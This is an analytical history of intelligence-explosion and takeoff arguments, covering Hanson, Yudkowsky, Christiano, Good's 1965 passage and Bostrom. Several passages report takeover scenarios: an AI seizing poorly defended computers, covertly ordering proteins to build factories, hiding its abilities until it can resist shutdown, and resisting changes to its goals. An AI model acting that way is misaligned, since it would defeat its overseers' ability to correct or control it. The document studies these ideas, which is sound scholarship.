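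For the foraging era, the steady doubling is close to an assumption. Hanson had three population estimates: 10,000 two million years ago, about half a million roughly 750,000 years ago, and 4 million in 10,000 BC. A constant doubling time roughly fits all three, but three points cannot rule out long pauses and spurts. Kremer used older estimates by Edward Deevey, in which population grew ten times as fast between 25,000 and 10,000 BC as it had a million years ago. Hanson discarded those as forty-year-old speculation. He may have been right, but the choice favours steady growth over continuous acceleration.

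Hanson also compared his curves with the best-fitting simple hyperbola, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. One would expect his curves to fit better, though, because they had eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

More recently, economists have questioned whether growth was exponential even in the industrial era. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity, output for a given amount of labour and capital, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Those amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, ran further tests and reached the same conclusion about constant amounts. Total output also depends on population and capital, so it could still have grown exponentially for a time. But three breaks since 1650 would make the industrial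 era look less like a single steady mode of growth, and would make the size of a typical jump even more uncertain.

### Why no single inventor appears

In all these accounts, a population or an economy accelerates. Kremer measured technology for the world as a whole, mainly because ideas spread. Given enough time, an invention adds to the technology of everyone in contact with the inventor. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer, because it had the skills and institutions to apply technology that was mostly invented elsewhere.

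Hanson added that producers depend on one another. A tractor has thousands of parts, so a great improvement in one usually makes the tractor only slightly better. The same is true of an industry, and even more so of the world economy. In his 2008 article, he wrote that most small gains come from the people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. He argued that even radical nanotechnology would mainly make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the American economy.

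Hanson made an exception for human labour, because every industry needs it and wages took about two thirds of all income in rich countries. His favoured route was whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth might cost only thousands. The economy would then speed up because a very large number of ordinary minds would be working. Hanson mentioned the idea of one machine that improves itself unnoticed for a week and takes over the world, but attributed it to "a few" people. He argued against it at length in his later dispute with Yudkowsky.

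The growth models can't settle that dispute, because neither can represent a project that keeps its discoveries to itself. Kremer's simple model has one level of technology for everyone in contact, and Hanson's has one total for output. Kremer's isolated regions come closer to the case of a secretive project. Where water kept ideas from spreading, the region with the most people pulled ahead, and by 1500 the Old World had eleven times Australia's land and more than 150 times its population density. Kremer's model would predict a widening lead for a large enough project that could learn from everyone else while keeping its own ideas secret.

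## 2008 to 2018: the dispute over whether one project could outgrow the world

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, about whether one project could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of a live debate from 2011, and a summary by Kaj Sotala.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its effects would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about the chance that one AI, written by programmers rather than copied from a brain, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. By Sotala's account, Hanson put this chance below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

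### A firm that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson began with a thought experiment about tools that people use to improve other tools. Sometimes these improvements form a loop. If the loop is short and the improvements are large, a whole set of tools can improve very quickly for a while. Such bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

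He then imagined a venture capitalist reading a business plan from a firm called UberTool. The firm has found a promising set of tools and intends to spend millions pushing them through such a burst. It may sell some minor patents but will keep its main improvements for its own tool developers. It will emerge only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

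None of these tools rewrites itself, so anyone who dismisses UberTool but fears a self-improving AI needs to say what makes the AI different.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals a system with hypertext, email, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. He foresaw such tools earlier than almost anyone, and he led a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thought a glimpse of modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders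 and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped with too small a part of the work. They could make it easier to copy and paste a sentence, but they could not improve the parts of the brain that think of good sentences. Sotala illustrates the point with a tool that makes one part of a team's work 50% better. If that part accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team improves by 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the team improves by 25%.

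Reliance on outside progress reduces the gain further. If a team produces only 1% of the progress it relies on, becoming 50% more productive speeds up that progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky accepted that such a team would not pull far ahead of the world. He expected an AI to escape both limits by doing most of the thinking itself and needing little from outsiders. His reply explains Engelbart's failure well, but much of Hanson's doubt was about whether an AI could be so independent of outsiders.

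### One AI, in weeks or hours

Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" at some point in the development of AI. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would become far more intelligent than anything else and could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop, probably including molecular nanotechnology. He and Hanson called this event "foom".

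Yudkowsky later allowed that programmers might need some years to bring the AI to the critical point, and said a two-year foom would still support his argument. Hanson remarked that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". His claim therefore depends much more on secrecy if the foom takes two years than if it takes a weekend.

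They also measured the gain differently. Hanson used something like economic output. The world has nearly ten billion people, so an AI able to take it over would need about ten billion times the capacity of one person, and it would presumably start far below one person. He guessed that it would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about 66 doublings. Over a week, that is one doubling every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky thought that two to six orders of magnitude, or roughly 7 to 20 doublings, would take the AI from the critical point to nanotechnology, and that further growth would follow.

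Yudkowsky based his expectation of speed on feedback. Reinvesting the interest on a bond turns steady growth into exponential growth, and he suggested that self-improvement has a similar effect, replacing y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y). For computing power that grows as y = eᵗ, this gives

dy/dt = eʸ

y = −ln(C − t)

where C is a constant, and y is infinite at t = C. The substitution is only a rough picture. If researchers simply thought y times as fast, the equation would be dy/dt = y². Starting from y = 1, the first equation reaches infinity at t = 0.37 and the second at t = 1. Yudkowsky didn't think one could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations. He concluded only that progress would either stall or explode, because steady growth at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

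Hanson replied that dozens of factors speed each other up in real economies, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps. A model with only two of those factors and no diminishing returns can easily produce an infinity.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about feedback, this argument does not show that the gains would be local to one project. He applied the equation dy/dt = eʸ to a whole civilisation of uploaded people running on computers that their own economy builds, so that explosion has many participants.

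### Whether improvements would spread

Yudkowsky's main argument for locality was that AIs would find it hard to share what they learned. Two AIs that saw an apple for the first time would each form a concept of it, and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Sharing would be hard even for two copies of one program, and much harder for AIs of different designs. An AI also could not easily sell an improvement in its own source code to another AI with different code. In 2008 a programmer could buy a database of chess games, but could not buy a standard package of learned content to plug into a new system.

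He accepted that very sophisticated AIs might trade general insights. But he thought that an AI able to adapt another AI's insight to its own code would already be able to do AI theory, and that the intelligence explosion would have started somewhere by then.

This argument leaves out the human programmers, who can read about a method and build it into many AIs long before any AI understands it. They would lose that ability only if the inventors kept the method secret or the leading AI improved too fast for people to follow.

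Hanson expected designs to converge. New technologies usually begin in many styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle into a form that later seems obvious. Firms with customers have more reason than academic visionaries to make their systems compatible. A programming language also improves faster when it has many users. An AI working alone would need a huge advantage to make up for lacking the improvements that everyone else shared.

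Hanson had earlier listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if winning once makes it easier to win again, or if the first to arrive can easily seize something valuable. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products reduce the gap. Yudkowsky agreed with all of these and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. They therefore agreed on most of the factors, but not on how they would apply to AI.

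Yudkowsky also argued that people would be in danger even if AIs shared everything with one another. Nobody can install a software improvement in a human brain, so people would be like a country that cannot adopt any new technology. Hanson replied that AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep peace among themselves, and that exterminating people would put those institutions at risk. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on locality, since it would apply equally to a thousand AIs with a thousand owners.

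### Secrets, factories and stolen computers

To keep its tools to itself, UberTool has to refuse sales, which Hanson thought real projects would find very hard. In his favoured case, brain emulation, a project would start selling copies of a worker once they cost well below the worker's wage, because the revenue would be irresistible even if selling risked more leaks. He also expected news of a success to attract enormous investment, and could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead. Yudkowsky expected AI projects with conflicting values to share less than Engelbart did, since Engelbart had little reason to hide the mouse from fellow scientists.

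Hanson also argued that factories depend on distant suppliers, so an AI would find it hard to build what it needed without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky imagined it inventing its own cover stories, ordering custom proteins over the internet with delivery in 72 hours, and using them to make molecular factories. Hanson answered that this credited a week-old machine with enough knowledge to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. The mail-order scenario describes what an AI might do after it had pulled far ahead, so it can't explain how the AI got ahead.

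Computing power is a better candidate for a local advantage. Yudkowsky described an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it had already planned. It might take over poorly defended computers across the internet or rent more processors. Even if ten thousand times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. Later improvements would also run on the added hardware, so each would do more to produce the next.

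An AI that seized the internet's spare computers might be able to defend them against other AIs, whereas many people can use the same idea. Hanson's list allowed for this kind of advantage. He also pointed out that competing teams would all have fast hardware and code they could modify. Renting more computers gives no lasting lead if a richer rival can rent them too. Stealing computers might give a lasting lead if the owners did not notice and switch them off.

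### Large insights or many small ones

By December 2008, Hanson thought the disagreement was mainly about what he called architecture, a system's most important and least modular features, and content, its many small, modular ones. If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and developers share it under common standards, the whole industry might grow very fast, but one project could hardly get far ahead. A local explosion would need a dense series of powerful architectural insights. Hanson imagined twenty, each doubling the system's effectiveness and helping it just enough to find the next. Together they would make it about a million times more effective, which he considered nowhere near enough.

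He compared a mind to New York. Anyone can find faults in the city's layout, but few people would move to an empty city with better streets. Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a machine that has to be right as a whole. He gave the example of a caller who dials 90% of a telephone number correctly and still doesn't reach the right person. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the same brain areas as people but cannot do most of what people do.

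Each analogy mainly restates its author's view, but the comparison with chimpanzees at least provides evidence. Yudkowsky took it to show that a small change in architecture can have an enormous effect. Hanson attributed the human advantage to culture, which helps a species little until it can pass on enough knowledge, and then helps a great deal. On his account, a large population overtook the chimpanzees because its members were better at sharing what they knew.

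In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought the result reflected little on him, because contrarians usually win such votes.

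### What earlier first movers gained

The motion referred to Hanson's main historical evidence, which concerns how much the first group to make a great innovation gained over everyone else.

| Innovation | What the first group gained, according to Hanson |
|---|---|
| Human brains | At most a few thousand individuals became the ancestors of everyone alive |
| Farming | Invading farmers contributed about 20% to 50% of the later population in the places he cited |
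| Industry | Western Europeans of 1500 increased their share of the world's descendants less than 2.5 times |

The last figure rests on a rough calculation. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more than half of people today descend from them. Dividing 50% by 18% gives about 2.8, slightly above his figure. This advantage is tiny compared with that of the first humans, though he noted that Western Europe gained more in income.

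Hanson thought the gains from innovations had become more equal because people could increasingly copy them without being replaced by their inventors, and because regions had come to depend on one another. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much more than the rest of Western Europe.

Hanson himself called these transitions a weak guide, and they apply to AI only if improvements in AI can spread as farming and industry did. Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the origin of life and of human minds, when the losers could not copy the winners.

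The dispute was partly about method. Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had tested on many cases. Yudkowsky still held that growth produced by unmodified human brains was no guide to what happens when somebody redesigns the brain.

### China and the chimpanzees

In his 2013 paper on the economics of the explosion, Yudkowsky recast the dispute as a question about returns. He returned to the chain reaction of his 2007 post, with k for the average number of further improvements that each one triggers, and described three possible outcomes:

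| Value of k | Name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each gain requires far more effort than the last, and progress dies out |
| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | AIs gradually speed up the world economy, and no single AI contributes much |
| Far above 1, with quick reinvestment | Intelligence explosion | The first AI that can sustain its own improvement vastly increases its intelligence |

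To illustrate the fizzle, he supposed that w units of thought yield log(w) units of improvement. If w is 100 and the logarithm is natural, the first yield is 4.61. Reinvesting it raises the yield to 4.65, and further rounds barely raise it.

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed the attribution. The table ties the size of the returns to the number of AIs that matter, although a whole community of AIs could also have a k far above 1. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his spectrum combined several independent questions.

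The first nuclear reactor shows why the table includes the condition "quick reinvestment". When Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI would also face a delay if it had to wait for new chip factories.

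Much of the paper uses human evolution to argue that returns are large. Natural selection is so slow that a gene giving a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. Yet selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from earlier ancestors to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky concluded that better brains had not become sharply harder to find, and that engineers should have an easier time than natural selection. This evidence concerns how hard it is to improve minds and does not show who would get the benefit.

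He took up that question in a section on local and distributed explosions. Knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, but the country that knows most does not keep pulling ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. He wrote that China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3% because China was catching up by cheaply importing what others had already discovered. But early humans did keep pulling ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not enter the chimpanzee gene pool.

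As with Kremer's isolated regions, the lead widens only if rivals can't obtain the gains. An AI project's training method could spread to rivals if published, as technology spreads between countries, or stay inside the project if kept secret, as human genes stayed inside the species. Even among humans there was no single winner, because a useful gene could spread through everyone who interbred.

### A takeoff measured in doublings

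In a 2018 post, "Takeoff Speeds", the AI researcher Paul Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added his own. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes this prediction, which became the usual definition of a slow takeoff. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

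The word "complete" has to mean that the four years end before the one year begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because output that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over the four years that include it. Two invented histories show the difference:

| Growth in years 1 to 4 | Output after four years, starting from 1 | Growth in year 5 | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% | 2.15 | 100% | Slow |
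| 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 1.13 | 100% | Fast |

Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. World output now grows by just under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years, while doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year.

The definition measures warning time, regardless of who produces the output. One company could account for all the growth in the first history. Hanson's forecast that the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to weeks or months could qualify as a fast takeoff, although it involves no runaway project. A slow takeoff makes locality less likely only indirectly, by giving rivals and governments more time to respond.

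Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because an important invention usually follows a slightly worse version that is already useful. He therefore expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky replied on several grounds in a later exchange. He argued that regulators might keep useful AI off the market, and he seriously suggested that AI might therefore destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. He added that an AI that expected people to switch it off might hide its ability until it was strong enough to resist. In either case, capability could rise smoothly while output hardly changed.

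He also doubted that capability would rise smoothly. He argued that the Wright brothers did not succeed by enlarging an aeroplane that almost flew, and that people were not just slightly more useful than chimpanzees. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for a long time. AI companies, by contrast, want useful products and will look for such improvements all along. This answer is a good reason to give the chimpanzee comparison less weight, but it works less well for an AI that conceals its abilities, because its developers would not know what it could do.

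By late 2026 world output had not doubled within four years, let alone one, so Christiano's prediction remained untested.

### How the predictions have fared

Some of the 2008 arguments can be checked without waiting for an intelligence explosion. About fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the debate's incidental predictions and gave Hanson a slightly better record overall. The last column gives a judgment on whether each score still holds in 2026.

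| Question | Who did better | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Holds |
| Would AI arrive before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Holds more strongly |
| Could AIs easily exchange what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Doubtful |
| Would one project's improvements help others? | Hanson, who said yes | Holds for methods that become known |
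| Did algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who said no | Holds for progress so far |
| Could a good design do without human knowledge? | Unclear | Still unclear |
| Would progress come from many small insights? | Hanson, who said yes, on one reading | Mostly holds |

The score for exchanging learned content was the most disputed. The review noted that AI developers had largely settled on neural networks, particularly the transformer design. They routinely adapted a network trained for one task to another, and could sometimes merge two image generators by averaging their internal numbers. Commenters replied that such merging was a special case and that developers mostly train new systems from scratch. Two language models can learn from each other's outputs, but they cannot readily exchange their internal contents. Hanson was right that designs would converge, but Yudkowsky's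 point that sharing thoughts directly is difficult still partly holds.

This difficulty has not stopped people from sharing methods. The review noted that a better transformer would help with speech, language and images alike. It also cited Yudkowsky's observation in his 2013 paper that chess programs benefited from shared techniques, although he kept his overall position. Such sharing depends on publication, staff changing jobs and rivals working out what the leader did. It is less reassuring when a laboratory stops publishing, though rival laboratories are still only months apart.

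Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. The review contrasted this with the years from 2012 to 2020, when the computing power used in large training runs doubled every six months. Leading AI systems still need far more computing power than any desktop has, and their need for expensive hardware makes an unnoticed project in a basement much less plausible. The score does not settle what very capable AIs might discover. One could find much more efficient algorithms, and the laboratory with the most computers might then gain the most from them.

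The evidence is mixed on whether AI systems need to learn from human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky counted in his favour. Language models, by contrast, learn from vast amounts of human writing. One commenter added that such systems mostly did not produce new knowledge, but AI systems have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians. They still begin with what people wrote, so Hanson was right about how developers would build them, but this may not limit how capable they become.

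In 2008 Yudkowsky also listed some things that should not happen if he was right. Programmers should not be able to push an AI that hardly modifies itself up to the human level, then to that of a very smart human, then a little beyond, with its intelligence still rising smoothly rather than exploding. AI development up to 2026 looks much like this, at least in mathematics and programming, where developers have trained one model after another to surpass most experts. Yudkowsky could reply that these models remain weaker than people in other ways and do not yet understand their own workings well enough to redesign themselves.

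## 2010 to 2025: how surveys and books retold Good's argument

Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote mostly for people who already knew the idea of an intelligence explosion. From 2010, other writers introduced it to philosophers, newcomers and general readers, usually starting from Good's 1965 passage. They differ in how much of the passage they quote and in what they describe as growing.

### Where the quotation stops

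Chalmers quoted Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine, the step from design to explosion, and the remark about the last invention. He ended the quotation at "need ever make", which leaves out the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers from about 2011, and *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) end it at the same word. All three put a full stop where Good had a comma, so a reader can't tell that anything is missing.

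The FAQ recommends Chalmers's paper, so whoever compiled it knew of that paper, but the quotation may have come from elsewhere. The cut is easy to make independently, because the sentence is complete without the condition and Good left the condition out of his own conclusions.

In his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat first printed the shortened version, with an ellipsis marking the gap. He then complained that two parts are almost always left out, and restored them. These were the condition, which he italicized, and the paper's opening sentence, on the survival of man. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also includes the condition. The extract on the reading service Bookmate introduces Good as Turing's chief statistician and perhaps the first person to state the essentials of the scenario.

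Cutting the condition turns the last sentence into an unconditional claim that people will never need to invent anything again, whereas Good made that depend on control. But the cut doesn't make the argument any more about a single machine, because Good's condition is also in the singular. It concerns whether the first machine will explain how to control it. By correcting the omission, Barrat brings back Good's worry about safety and also directs attention to the first machine. Good uses the plural in the sentence that everyone quoted, where an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines".

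### What the authors say is growing

Chalmers kept the plural in his argument, which describes a series of systems. In his later reply to 26 commentaries, he again defined the explosion as a process in which "each generation of intelligent systems" creates more intelligent ones.

The step before that series begins, from human-level AI to AI above the human level, depends on improving a method. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm would probably qualify. Biological reproduction does not, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation doesn't qualify by itself either, since beyond some point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. No machine has to improve itself at this step, and any laboratory that knew the method could extend it.

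He did allow that a system far below human level might start the series if it could improve itself or design others, but he thought it unclear whether such systems were possible.

The FAQ replaces Good's better machines with a single machine that improves itself, and gives no reason for the change. Straight after the quotation, it describes a scenario in which people design a machine that surpasses them at designing AI, and adds that "this machine could improve its own intelligence faster and better than humans can". The machine would become more skilled at improving itself, and this loop would quickly make it vastly more intelligent than any human.

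The institute had paraphrased Good similarly before. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) says Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to "make themselves smarter". This paraphrase keeps the plural "machines" but replaces design with self-modification, which had only a minor part in Good's paper.

In the institute's fullest survey, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon were more careful, calling the "self" in "self-improvement" something of a misnomer. An AI might edit its own code, but it might also create new AIs that run independently, or several AIs might work together on the next generation. They thought a large population of machines smarter than people could produce a rapid series of improvements. They mentioned the disputes over whether the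 takeoff would be local and whether it would end in a singleton, but deliberately left both aside.

Muehlhauser and Salamon also wrote that they did not assume early AIs would be "geographically local". This remark is about physical location, and it is compatible with locality in the sense that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, because a company could run one AI in data centres on four continents and still keep all the gains.

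Barrat initially left open whether the explosion would involve one machine or several. He wrote that Good's machine might repeatedly improve itself or simply make smarter machines, and that "this machine or machines" would leave human brainpower behind. Later in the same chapter, he imagined how Good might have reached the idea through machine learning. That reconstruction includes only one machine, which becomes better at making itself smarter as it gets smarter.

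Critics also retold the argument. Thorstad begins with "artificial agents" that gain the ability to improve their own intelligence and soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators. His version has many agents, each of which modifies itself. Chalmers also had many agents but did not require them to modify themselves, and the FAQ described a single self-modifying agent.

### A critic's version of Good

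El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that warnings about superintelligence distract the public from surveillance and the concentration of economic power. El Louadi treats Good's argument as the foundation of those warnings and writes that an ultraintelligent machine could redesign itself faster and more effectively than human engineers could. In the next sentence, El Louadi writes that each round would produce a machine better able to design the next, which is closer to Good's argument.

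El Louadi also writes that the process would end in intelligence "far beyond the human level in all respects", and attributes the quoted words to page 33 of Good's paper. Those words are not in the passage where Good defines the machine and describes the explosion. The closest wording there is that the machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" and that human intelligence would be "left far behind". The difference in substance is small, although "in all respects" covers more than intellectual activities.

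The change from a machine that designs other machines to one that redesigns itself matters more, because it affects what counts as evidence. El Louadi reports that by November 2025 no AI architecture had shown sustained and autonomous self-improvement, and that human researchers had conceived every major architectural advance since 2023. This looks like a failed prediction if Good's claim is about a machine that redesigns itself. But if the claim is about machines taking over the work of designing machines, it also matters how much of that work they do. Ord's examples of AI systems that help write code for new AI systems are relevant to this second reading, even if no system has redesigned itself.

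On either reading, Good's prediction depended on a machine that El Louadi doesn't think existed in 2025. Like Good's missed dates, the machine's absence is evidence against forecasts of when it would arrive, but it doesn't test the argument that an explosion would follow. El Louadi also draws a curve for the fast takeoff that Good and Bostrom supposedly predicted, although Good gave no rate of improvement to base one on.

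El Louadi's figures on returns are for the AI industry as a whole. El Louadi reports that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Diminishing returns across the industry would be a problem for any account of the explosion, whether it involves one machine or many. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models were at around 90% by 2025, so the gains had to shrink however fast the models were improving.

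The table sets out the retellings that quote or closely paraphrase Good.

| Retelling | How much of Good's passage | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | A paraphrase | Machines that make themselves smarter |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Up to "need ever make" | A series of systems, each designing the next |
| MIRI, about 2011 | Up to "need ever make" | One machine that improves itself |
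| Barrat, 2013 | With the condition, and the paper's opening sentence | A "machine or machines" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | With the condition | One system, with help from its project and the world |
| El Louadi, 2025 | A paraphrase, with words that are not in the passage | A machine that redesigns itself |

Retellings that kept Good's condition did not always keep his series of machines. Chalmers cut the condition and kept the series, while Bostrom kept the condition and wrote mostly about a single system.

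### Bostrom on one winner and many powers

Of these books and papers, *Superintelligence* discusses most fully how many machines there might be. Bostrom described five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. El Louadi's summary omits networks and organisations, the path least like a single machine.

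Bostrom also distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of anything that exists now. His earlier definition had excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. In the book, a community could qualify if it performed well enough, though existing ones do not. Bostrom added that if its members were integrated closely enough, they might become one large mind, much as Good had suggested in 1962.

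When he turned to speed, he wrote about one system. His basic equation is

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power", or skilled effort, that goes into improving it, and R is its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. The effort comes from three places:

O = effort by the system + effort by its project + effort by the rest of the world

At first, people do nearly all the work of improving the system. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which most of the improvement comes from the system's own work.

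A simple case shows what the crossover does. Suppose that R is a constant k, that the system contributes effort equal to its intelligence, and that people contribute a steady amount P. Then

dI/dt = (P + I)/k

I = (I₀ + P)e^(t/k) − P

where I₀ is the starting intelligence. Let I₀ be 1, P be 10 and k be one year. The system reaches 10, the crossover, after about 0.6 years. Without human help it would need 2.3 years to get there. After the crossover people matter less and less, and the system's intelligence comes close to doubling every 0.7 years. If R also falls as the system improves, growth can become hyperbolic. A rising R could instead stop growth from accelerating at all.

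Bostrom's equation is defined for one system. If forty laboratories have similar systems, the other thirty-nine appear only as part of the rest of the world's effort, and tracking each of them would take a separate equation. The equation can therefore show when a system becomes the main source of its own progress, but not whether it outpaces the others.

Bostrom considered separately whether one project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. He compared the length of a takeoff with the time between competitors. In past races for important technologies, the leader was typically months or a few years ahead. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one begins. If it lasts decades, many projects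 can go through it together. A takeoff of months or years could have either result.

This is a real argument for a single winner, but it depends on speed, as Yudkowsky's five-second example did. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. The comparison also depends on the gap between projects lasting, and a leak or theft during the takeoff could close it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom devoted a chapter to the possibility that many powers would share the world after the transition to machine superintelligence. Human wages might then fall, as in Hanson's growth model, even below the cost of living. Anyone could copy digital workers cheaply, so their number might grow until each earned only enough to pay for its computing. A singleton (a single global decision-maker) could still form later, by treaty or because one power pulled ahead.

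### From one machine to the aims of safety work

The number of machines affects what people should do beforehand. If one machine decides the future, the obvious aim is to give that machine the right goals. Spelled out, the inference needs several assumptions:

1. One system becomes far more capable than everything else.
2. It can then stop any later system from undoing what it does.
3. Its goals stay the same while it improves itself or builds successors.
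4. Good goals will not come about by themselves.

If all four hold, people have one chance, which they must take before the first system pulls ahead. Good's passage includes none of them. His condition about docility is closest to the last, but it concerns whether the machine will help people control it.

Bostrom argued for each of them, supporting the first with his comparison of takeoffs and leads. He argued that a system with a decisive advantage would have reason to use it against rivals, because they might interfere with its plans. It would usually also resist changes to its goals, since such changes would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. He also held that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. Four of the book's fifteen chapters deal mainly with ways to control such a system or to choose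 its values. With forty projects instead of one, most of these methods would be just as useful to each project, but they would no longer be enough, because well-behaved machines could still displace human workers.

The Singularity Institute concentrated on the third assumption. Yudkowsky and colleagues described its main approach as Friendly AI, meaning AI whose benevolent motives stay "reliably stable under self-improvement". They argued that an AI that correctly foresaw the effect of a change to its own code would reject any change that gave it worse goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

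Foreseeing every effect would be difficult. The paper notes that an AI might make a million changes to its code one after another, none of which could be allowed to have catastrophic effects. If each change independently had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the AI would have only a 37% chance of getting through them all. Raising that to 99% would require reducing the risk per change to about one in a hundred million. Ordinary testing could not establish such a figure, which helps explain why the institute was interested in mathematical guarantees.

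This research programme follows from self-modification and would be needed even if a thousand firms owned self-modifying AIs. Treating it as the primary approach to the whole problem requires further justification. The paper argues that the explosion may be sudden, because the first AI able to do AI research might reach superintelligence before policy-makers could respond. It also suggests that the first self-improving AIs may shape the future as the first replicating molecule shaped life. It says much less about whether one of those AIs would get ahead of the others, and its list of research topics includes ways to avoid an arms race.

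The FAQ gives no argument for why a single machine's goals would decide the outcome. According to MIRI, success with Friendly AI could mean the difference between a solar system of unprecedented happiness and one converted into parts that serve "the superintelligence's goals". Yet when MIRI explains why nobody can keep superintelligences locked up, it expects other laboratories or independent programmers to be "only weeks or decades away" from building a second, a third and a fourth. Hundreds of people around the world would then build them for hundreds of purposes. One friendly machine would secure the good outcome only if it restrained all the others. It might manage that with a lead of decades, but with a lead of weeks it would also have to grow very fast.

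The FAQ may have taken the idea of a single machine from the quotation, since the singular comes directly after Good's words, but nothing in the text documents the connection. The dates are also evidence against tracing the safety programme to Good. The institute published a book-length plan for Friendly AI in 2001, and Yudkowsky's account of seed AI, written a year later, didn't mention Good. The institute seems to have already been pursuing safety when it added the quotation.

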